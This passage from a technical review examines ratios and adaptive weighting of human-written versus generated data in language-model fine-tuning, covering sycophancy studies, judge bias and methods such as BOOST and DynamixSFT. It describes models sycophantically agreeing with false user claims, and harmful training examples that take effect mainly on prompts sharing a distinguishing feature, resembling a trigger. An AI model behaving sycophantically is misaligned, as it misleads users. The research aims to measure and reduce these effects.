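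Real training need not follow this proportional rule. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by mixing five parts of new data with one part of ordinary instruction data. A program generated the new examples by filling in a template with data from 17 human-labelled datasets. In each example, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with a claim, such as whether a film review was positive, and the correct answer did not depend on the professor's opinion. The researchers removed claims that the model could not already judge correctly, because those would only teach it to answer at random.

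The test used false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that a professor of mathematics claimed to believe. For models with 62 billion parameters, a mixture with only 16% new data was enough to change the results markedly. Larger shares made little further difference unless they replaced the ordinary instruction data entirely. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, started agreeing with every false sum.

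Reducing sycophancy on political and philosophical questions took a far larger share of the new data. Sycophancy fell most as the share rose from 66% to 83% and then to 100%. At 83%, models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10% less often than before. A share that is more than enough to reduce one form of sycophancy could therefore be too small for another.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the method still worked on a recent small model, reducing its sycophancy score from 0.24 to 0.01 on 100 test questions. Those questions had the same true-or-false format as the training data, so the test was much easier than a conversation about politics.

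Sycophancy can also be spread so thinly through a dataset that filtering out suspicious examples does little to reduce it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on a small part of one preference dataset did not make a model sycophantic, and that it took at least 75,000 examples to match the sycophancy produced by the full dataset. Yet removing more than 70% of the dataset left the level of sycophancy unchanged.

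Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of harmful examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied harmful examples that had little effect when a model trained on them alone. After the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the model learned the unwanted behaviour, but showed it mainly on prompts that shared a distinguishing feature with the harmful examples.

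Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. The problem examples alone don't show whether the behaviour goes with the task in general or with the distinguishing feature. Clean examples of the same task rule out the first possibility. Unrelated instruction data did not cause the effect on its own.

Clarke and colleagues observed the effect with both harmless and harmful traits, but mostly in small models, so it may be weaker in larger ones. It is still a good reason to test a suspect subset within the full mixture as well as by itself. Source tags in prompts are also a distinguishing feature, so a developer who uses them should check the model's behaviour under each tag.

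### Knowledge and human preference

A change in the training mix may help a model on one kind of test and hurt it on another, and average scores can hide this. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a "performance seesaw", in which a model gains knowledge but people like its answers less. They designed a dataset to avoid this. To build it, they had a model clean up web documents on subjects such as history, law and psychology, write an instruction to fit each one, and then answer the instruction with the document in view.

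Peng and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on about 230,000 of these pairs, and compared the result with models tuned on 14 other instruction datasets, most of them also generated. Some of the scores were:

| Training data | Writing | Emotional perception | World knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.0 | 25.1 | 77.1 | 76.9 |
| Bonito | 22.9 | 3.4 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| LongForm | 21.2 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
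| Magpie | 42.6 | 40.2 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| HSS-Synth | 60.0 | 51.3 | 76.8 | 77.9 |

Bonito and LongForm come closest to a trade-off, with gains of about two points in common sense but large losses in writing and emotional perception. Across all 15 datasets, writing scores ranged from 21.2 to 60.0, while world knowledge stayed between 75.8 and 77.5, so instruction tuning evidently changed how the model wrote far more than what it knew. Peng and colleagues say that their data improve both, but the table supports a more modest claim, that the large gains in writing came with almost no loss of knowledge.

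They also trained on fractions of their dataset to find out where each ability stopped improving:

| Ability | Fraction of the dataset | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and comprehension | about 10% | 23,000 |
| Writing, emotional and social skills | about 20% | 46,000 |
| Following precise instructions | about 33% | 76,000 |

Every pair in the dataset was generated, so these fractions don't measure the share of generated data in a mix. They suggest that a developer who mainly wants to preserve knowledge can stop adding pairs much sooner than one who wants a model to follow detailed instructions. The exact numbers probably depend on the base model, which already had most of the knowledge.

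No people rated the answers behind the "human preference" scores for writing, and Claude models graded most of the writing and emotional tests. LongForm's low scores are a reason for caution about these grades. LongForm uses the web documents themselves as answers, while HSS-Synth has a model write the answers. The documents may make poor answers to instructions, or the Claude judges may have preferred text that sounded like a model's.

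### How much judges favour related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured one form of this bias. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, and tuned a separate student model on each model's answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the rates from its teacher and the other student's teacher. Their bias score is the relative difference, averaged over the two students. If the students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. The scores, averaged over two benchmarks, were:

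| The two teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair judges. The score compares two judges with each other, so any bias they share, including a general bias toward model-written text, would cancel out.

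Comparing a model's judgements with human verdicts avoids this problem. Li, Sun and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared, where one answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 overturned human verdicts against these related models more often than verdicts in their favour, with a gap of 17.8 percentage points between the two error rates. Adjusting GPT-4's judgements with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

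The experiment with mixed data is the most relevant to choosing a ratio. The researchers kept the training set at 30,000 pairs and took 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers from one of the judges and the rest from datasets they describe as human-written. The bias grew with the generated share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

A judge's bias can reverse the result of a search for the best ratio. Suppose people prefer a model tuned on generated pairs to one tuned on human-written pairs 45% of the time. A bias of 12 points, roughly what a score of 23.6% implies, would raise the judge's figure to 57%. The developer would then increase the generated share and make the model worse.

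Style and formatting account for much of the bias. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their teachers' style, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems.

Judges can also favour longer answers, which helps generated data. Even with AlpacaEval 2.0's length correction, Li, Sun and colleagues measured a bias of about 18% for GPT-4o and Gemini, so length correction is useful but not sufficient.

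### Comparing judges with people

Some of this preference for a model's style could be reasonable, since headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this by showing two human readers and five judges the same 30 pairs of answers, with and without such formatting. Four of the judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human readers. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only two readers, one of them an author of the paper.

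Two studies of other kinds of text had similar results. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. The model judge rated the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the model-written feedback higher. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analysed more than 94,000 judgements of summaries. Nearly all the judges favoured model-written summaries more strongly when they shared fewer words with the human-written ones. Judges may therefore penalise human writing more when it differs more from model writing.

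The bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a model rewrite human documents and found that a judge from the same model family showed no strong preference for the rewritten versions. The judge was assessing whether documents were relevant to a search, and rewriting a document may not change its relevance. Style can more easily affect the judgment when a judge is asked which of two answers is better.

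People sometimes clearly prefer human writing. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), 38 people rated dialogues for professional training and preferred the human-written responses. These improved over the course of a conversation while the model's got worse, a decline that a test of single answers would have missed. Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgements largely matched the raters', so an automatic judge can favour human writing.

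Lu and colleagues compared texts, however, and a model tuned on better texts does not necessarily give better answers. The evidence on tuned models is more limited. *TeachLM* (2025) tuned a model on real tutoring sessions, and staff who played students found it less wordy and better at asking open questions. The staff knew which model they were testing, and the informal trial included no model tuned on model-generated sessions.

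*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. It paired human-written instructions with model-written answers, and three of the four models tuned on these pairs beat their counterparts tuned on Magpie's fully generated ones. GPT-4 did the scoring, but a general preference for model-like style should have affected both sides about equally, because models wrote the answers in both datasets. The result is reasonable evidence for using human-written instructions, but it doesn't show whether human-written answers would help.

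In a direct test, people would compare answers from two models, one tuned on human answers and one on generated answers to the same instructions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The test would need more ratings than these small checks collected. With 50 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and reducing that to two points takes about 625 comparisons.

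## Do adaptive weights beat a fixed ratio?

Adaptive weights have beaten simple mixing in several experiments, but the researchers did not tune the fixed ratios they used for comparison. Some adaptive methods follow a schedule set before training, such as lowering the weight on human-written data every round. Others learn weights during training, either one for each source or one for each example.

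*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish model tuned on more than 20 million instructions, some written by people and some generated by Mixtral. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues multiplied the loss on each example by a quality score between 0 and 1. The scores did not depend on anything that happened in training, so the weights were fixed, even though they differed between examples.

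Data selection can be adaptive too. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) repeatedly picked the questions their student model was least sure of and had a teacher model write similar ones. This worked better than generating the same number of pairs in advance, but it changes which pairs are in the dataset, not how they are weighted.

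### Changing the weight from round to round

The best weight of He and colleagues, 0.24 for the backtranslation numbers, is the best only among rules that use the same weight in every round. Their error formula also shows what a changing weight could gain. With E_(t−1) and k as before (the previous model's error and the size ratio), the best human weight for round t is

w_t = (E_(t−1) + k) / (1 + E_(t−1) + k)

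A lower error in one round can only lower the error in the next, so choosing the best weight for each round is also best overall. With k = 0.077, the human weight starts at 0.52, because the first generated batch comes from a model that has seen only one batch of human data. It then falls towards 0.24 as the generated data improve:

| Rule | Human weight | Error after 5 rounds | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
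| Pooling | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Best constant weight for the long run | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Best constant weight for 5 rounds | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Best weight for each round | 0.52, falling to 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

After five rounds, the adaptive schedule's error is 65% lower than pooling's but only 3% lower than that of a constant weight chosen for five rounds. In the long run, it has no advantage over the best constant weight. An experimenter who compared the schedule only with pooling would credit adaptation with a gain that comes almost entirely from using a sensible weight.

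A fair test therefore has to tune the fixed ratio as carefully as the adaptive method. It should also give both methods the same computation, mix actual human-written and model-generated data, and use human-written validation data separate from both the training and test data.

### When the number of rounds is known

Schedules can help more when generated data are almost unlimited. Suppose that each round brings a fixed, small number of new human examples and that the developer has to discard the old ones. As k approaches zero, the error after T rounds with a constant human weight w is roughly

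w/2 + (1 − w)^(2T)

for small w. The first term is noise from the most recent human batches, and the second is what remains of the first model's error. For any fixed w, the second term vanishes as the rounds go by but the first does not, so the error has a floor. The floor exists because the newest batch always has the same influence, however many batches came before it.

A smaller w lowers the error floor but makes the influence of the first batch fade more slowly. For T planned rounds, the best w is about log(4T)/(2T), which shrinks as T grows. The error then falls at a rate of log T/T, as He and colleagues report. For 100 rounds, the best w is about 0.03, and the final error is 1.7% of the error from one human batch. Averaging all 101 human batches, including the one used for the first model, would give 1.0%.

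This weight depends on T but stays the same in all T rounds, so it is a well-chosen constant. A schedule that changes the weight each round can remove the logarithm. If the human weight in round t is 1/(t + 1), the model equals the plain average of every human batch so far, and its error is 1/(t + 1).

Both rules need a very large amount of generated data, because the generated examples must reproduce the previous model's estimate with almost no noise. At a human weight of 0.03, even 1,000 generated examples for every human one would nearly double the error after 100 rounds. Developers who have kept the old human data don't need either rule.

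### Training on human examples last

Within a single round, the simplest schedule is to train on generated data first and human data second. For linear regression, this order removes the error floor that remains when the two are mixed. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this order on language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They had about 1,000 human-annotated examples for each of three tasks, and a 70-billion-parameter teacher model generated 100,000 more.

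Training on the human examples last scored higher than mixing them with the generated data in all nine combinations of task and model. The gains were 0.3 to 0.5 points in translation from Assamese, 0.9 to 2.4 in summarising dialogues, and 0.1 to 0.3 in science questions. The science test has 672 questions, so its gains amount to about two questions at most. Adding the generated data at all made a much larger difference, raising the smallest model's accuracy on the science questions from 38% to 70%.

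This experiment uses the right sources, but human examples made up only about 1% of the mixture, and the researchers did not try upsampling them. The training objectives also differed. In the mixture, the student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on all the data. In the two-stage version, it learned the generated answers as ordinary text and matched the teacher's probabilities only on the human examples. Either difference could account for gains this small. The two-stage version clearly took less compute for the teacher's probabilities, since it needed them for about 1,000 examples instead of 101,000.

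Ordering the data does not always help. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained command-line agents first on adapted versions of existing datasets and then on generated tasks, which worked no better than mixing all the data. Because the generated data came last, this result is not evidence against finishing with human data.

In a pilot study for an adaptive method, *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divided an instruction collection into thirds by how well another model predicted the answers. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the thirds in order from least to most predictable gave an average score of 26.4 over ten benchmarks, and the reverse order gave 25.9. Ordinary training on the shuffled collection gave 26.7 in the paper's main experiment.

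### Learning a weight for each dataset

DynamixSFT itself adjusts how often training draws on each dataset. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Every 50 steps, it measures how much one training step on each dataset would reduce the loss on that dataset. It averages these rewards over time into a score Q and samples each dataset with a probability proportional to

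(original share) · exp(β · Q)

The method then replaces 30% of this distribution with equal sampling, so that every dataset is still sampled. Before this step, with β = 4 and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, a dataset that always had the highest reward would be sampled up to 55 times as often, relative to its size, as one that always had the lowest. Equal sampling narrows this gap.

Shin and colleagues tested it on the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 collections, which have 16 and 19 datasets, and averaged ten benchmarks:

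| Sampling rule | Tülu 2, 1B model | Tülu 2, 8B model | Tülu 3, 1B model | Tülu 3, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every dataset | 24.8 | 46.7 | 28.7 | 56.7 |
| In proportion to size | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.4 | 61.6 |
| Best of three earlier adaptive methods | 27.0 | 51.0 | 31.7 | 62.2 |
| DynamixSFT | 27.7 | 52.6 | 33.1 | 63.1 |

The gains of 1.0 to 2.6 points over proportional sampling are larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation below 0.25). They are the best evidence for adaptive weights in ordinary instruction tuning, but the fixed baselines were weak. Shin and colleagues tried many settings of β and other parameters for their own method, while the two fixed rules had no parameters to tune. DynamixSFT also starts from a blend of 70% proportional and 30% equal sampling, which could by itself account for some of the gain, but nobody tested that blend as a fixed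 ratio.

The method relies on the original shares. When the researchers removed them from the formula, the 1-billion-parameter model's score on Tülu 2 fell to 25.9, or to 26.3 if sampling started out proportional. Both scores are below that of plain proportional sampling, so the rewards alone were a poor basis for setting weights.

The reward could be misleading for human-written and generated data in particular. It favours the dataset whose loss is falling fastest, and a model may quickly learn a generated style that people don't want. The Tülu collections contain both kinds of data, but the study did not separate them and used no human validation data to detect this problem.

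Some methods that learn weights end up with a fixed ratio. DoReMi, an earlier method for pretraining, adapts the weights while training a small model, then keeps them constant while training the large one. *DataFlex* (2026) provides a common framework to compare DoReMi with a method that keeps adjusting the weights during the main run, but its models train from scratch on web text, code and books. Its default baseline uses the natural proportions of those sources, not a tuned ratio.

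### How two-level optimisation works

A more direct approach is to choose the weights that lead to the best model on trusted validation data. This is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The inner problem trains a model θ on weighted examples:

θ*(w) = the θ that minimises Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ(θ)

The outer problem chooses the weights w that minimise the validation loss of θ*(w).

Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every set of weights. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid that by training two copies of the model side by side. Their method, BOOST, repeats four steps:

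1. Train an auxiliary copy on the weighted mixture of real and generated data.
2. Reset the main copy to match it.
3. Train the main copy on the validation data and the weighted mixture together.
4. Compare the two copies' losses on each training example and adjust the weights.

An example loses weight if the main copy has a higher loss on it than the auxiliary copy. That means learning the validation data has made the example harder to fit, so the example and the validation data probably teach different things. An example gains weight if learning the validation data has made it easier to fit.

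ScaleBiO, an earlier method, uses the same objective to learn one weight for each source. BOOST instead trains a small network that takes a numerical summary of each example and outputs its weight. Similar examples therefore get similar weights, which makes the method less able to overfit than if it learned a separate weight for each example.

### The BOOST experiments

Verma and colleagues tested BOOST on three multi-turn tasks: guessing an object in Twenty Questions, selling a car, and finding a product in a simulated online shop. They used offline reinforcement learning, not instruction tuning. The model learns from stored conversations to predict how much reward will follow each word, and favours words with high predicted rewards.

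For every real conversation, the model to be tuned generated another, starting from the real opening and writing both sides. The generated share was therefore always 50%.

With small training sets and the simpler of two training methods, the average rewards were:

| Training data and weights | Shop (Llama-3-8B) | Car sales (GPT-2) | Twenty Questions (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data, unweighted | 0.24 | 26.7 | 1.0 |
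| Real and generated, unweighted | 0.23 | 31.1 | 1.0 |
| The same, without generated failures | 0.25 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| The same, with weights set by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.23 | 19.9 | 1.1 |
| ScaleBiO, one learned weight per source | 0.35 | 41.6 | 2.8 |
| Real data only, learned weight per example | 0.32 | 36.3 | 2.9 |
| BOOST | 0.40 | 40.9 | 3.5 |

With the other training method, BOOST beat ScaleBiO on all three tasks, by 0.38 to 0.33, 34.9 to 29.1 and 0.53 to 0.51. Learning two source weights thus gave most of the improvement over unweighted mixing, and weighting individual examples usually added a little more. Many of the gaps between BOOST and ScaleBiO are only one or two standard errors. Those errors measure variation across the 64 test conversations but not across training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

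Filtering and the weights from Claude did badly, and on car sales both were worse than using no generated data. The filter relied on the generator's label for whether a conversation had succeeded, which is a weak test. Kessler and colleagues also found that easy-to-compute measures of the student's uncertainty usually worked at least as well as scores from a stronger model.

Generated data helped consistently only when training sets were small. BOOST beat learned weights on real data alone in all eight comparisons with small training sets, but in only three of six with larger ones.

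### An advantage from the validation data

The large gains over unweighted training are not a fair measure of weighting, because BOOST, ScaleBiO and the version with only real data all train the main copy on validation data that the unweighted methods never see. Verma and colleagues divided the tasks by category, such as fruits or tools in Twenty Questions, and tested every model on categories missing from the training set. The validation data came from the same categories as the test, so the weighted methods could learn directly from real examples of the tasks in the test.

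How much this matters depends on a parameter α, which sets the weight on the training mixture relative to the validation data. In the shop task, α starts at 0.1, so validation data get 91% of the weight in the main copy's loss. In Twenty Questions with the simpler training method, where Verma and colleagues report their largest relative gain (from 1.0 to 3.5), α starts at zero. While α is zero, the main copy learns only from validation data and the example weights don't change. In car sales with the same method, α starts at 10 and validation data get only 9% of the weight, so they are less likely to explain the gain there.

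The validation sets may not have been very small either. Verma and colleagues describe cutting the training data for Twenty Questions to 2.5% in the small-data experiments, but do not mention cutting the validation data. If they kept all of the validation data and the categories were of similar size, they had about 600 conversations for training and 4,800 for validation.

The weights seem to have changed little. For the shop task, the paper gives an example of a good generated conversation, which ends in a correct purchase, and a bad one, in which the model clicks on a product that was never listed. The weight of the good one rose by 5.2% and the weight of the bad one fell by 2.8%. Both changes are in the right direction, but it's hard to see how changes this small could alone raise the average reward by two thirds.

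An unweighted run that included the validation data would have separated the two explanations. The comparisons between BOOST, ScaleBiO and learned weights on real data don't have this problem, because all three used the same validation data. They support the more modest conclusions that weighting each example can work somewhat better than weighting each source, and that self-generated data can help when real data are scarce.

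Even those conclusions may not carry over to human-written seed pairs. GPT-4 produced the "real" conversations for the shop task, so that part of the experiment compares data from a strong model with data from a weaker one. The researchers also fixed the ratio at one to one and did not try upsampling the real data.

The learned weights give one reason to doubt that any single ratio is ideal, because they did not split neatly by source. BOOST raised the weight of some generated conversations and lowered the weight of some real ones. Generated conversations tended to get more weight when they resembled real ones. The correlation between their weight and their distance from real ones was weak in the shop task (−0.10) and moderate in car sales (−0.49).

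### Weights without validation data

*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a weight for each example from the model's own losses, with no validation set. The weights are meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. In one baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on a small image dataset cut an image classifier's accuracy on its original task from 70% to 35%.

Leaving out a term that rewards variety, the weight on an example is proportional to

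exp[(−λ · original loss + (1 − λ) · current loss) / τ]

The original loss is the loss under the model before tuning, and τ controls how unequal the weights can be. In the default schedule, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so training starts with examples that had low loss under the original model and ends with those that still have high loss under the current model. The variety term gives extra weight to examples whose internal representations differ from the rest.

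*DRIVE* reports a better overall balance between old and new tasks than competing methods, in both image and language models. The experiments do not separate human from generated data, so they can't show whether the method beats a tuned ratio of the two. The formula would probably favor self-generated answers at first, because a model usually has a low loss on its own output. If self-generated answers had an average loss of 0.5 and human answers 1.5, with τ = 1, each generated pair would start with 2.7 times the weight of a human one. If the gap persisted, human pairs would have the higher weight by the end of training.

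That reversal resembles training on human data last, but the method cannot distinguish an informative human answer from a wrong one, because both can have a high loss. If a developer has not checked the generated answers, the method could give errors the most weight late in training. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that loss-based estimates of an example's value agreed well with estimates from validation data (rank correlation of 0.83), but the agreement might be weaker in a dataset with many wrong answers.

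### What adaptive weights cost

Shin and colleagues estimate that DynamixSFT requires 12.7% extra computation and that the three earlier adaptive methods require 139% to 760%. The 12.7% includes only one forward pass per dataset at each update. The method as they describe it also takes a trial training step on each dataset and measures the loss again, which would raise the extra computation to about 50%. An extra 760% would be enough to complete seven more training runs, each with a different fixed ratio.

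BOOST trains its two copies for equal numbers of steps, so it needs about twice the training of a single model, but it saves memory by sharing most of the network between them. The method also depends heavily on its stabilising measures. In one ablation on the shop task, the average reward was 0.43 with all of these measures, 0.27 when the main copy was not reset to match the auxiliary one, and 0.21 when the copies and the weights were all updated at once. Neither of the last two beat unweighted training on the same mixture, which scored 0.28.

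Searching for a fixed ratio on a smaller model takes less compute, but the ratio may not transfer to the larger one. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason not to use pretraining methods that rely on small proxy models. Instead, it calculates fixed weights for a given data budget, using a formula that relates the loss to the amount of data from each domain.

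Unequal weights also reduce the amount of data that a model effectively learns from. If the weights wᵢ add up to one, the effective number of examples is

1 / Σ wᵢ²

With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the effective sample size is 1,000. If 50 favoured examples share half the weight, it drops to 190. Verma and colleagues prove a bound on performance that includes a penalty for this drop and another for data that differ from the target tasks. But the bound assumes weights fixed in advance, so it does not cover the risk of fitting the weights to chance features of the validation set.

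That risk exists even for a single ratio. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings and measures each one's accuracy on the same number of validation examples, 200. If the true accuracy is 50% and the errors are independent, the winner will appear about 6.6 points better than it is. The errors are usually correlated when every setting is tested on the same examples, which makes the overestimate smaller. Learning a weight for every example allows far more ways to fit the noise. The developer needs a separate human-written test set to find out whether any of the gain is real.

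Holding out human pairs also leaves fewer for training. In the mean-estimation problem, setting aside 500 of 3,200 seed pairs raises the error from the human data by 19%. A developer choosing only one ratio can then return the 500 pairs to the training set and train once more with that ratio.
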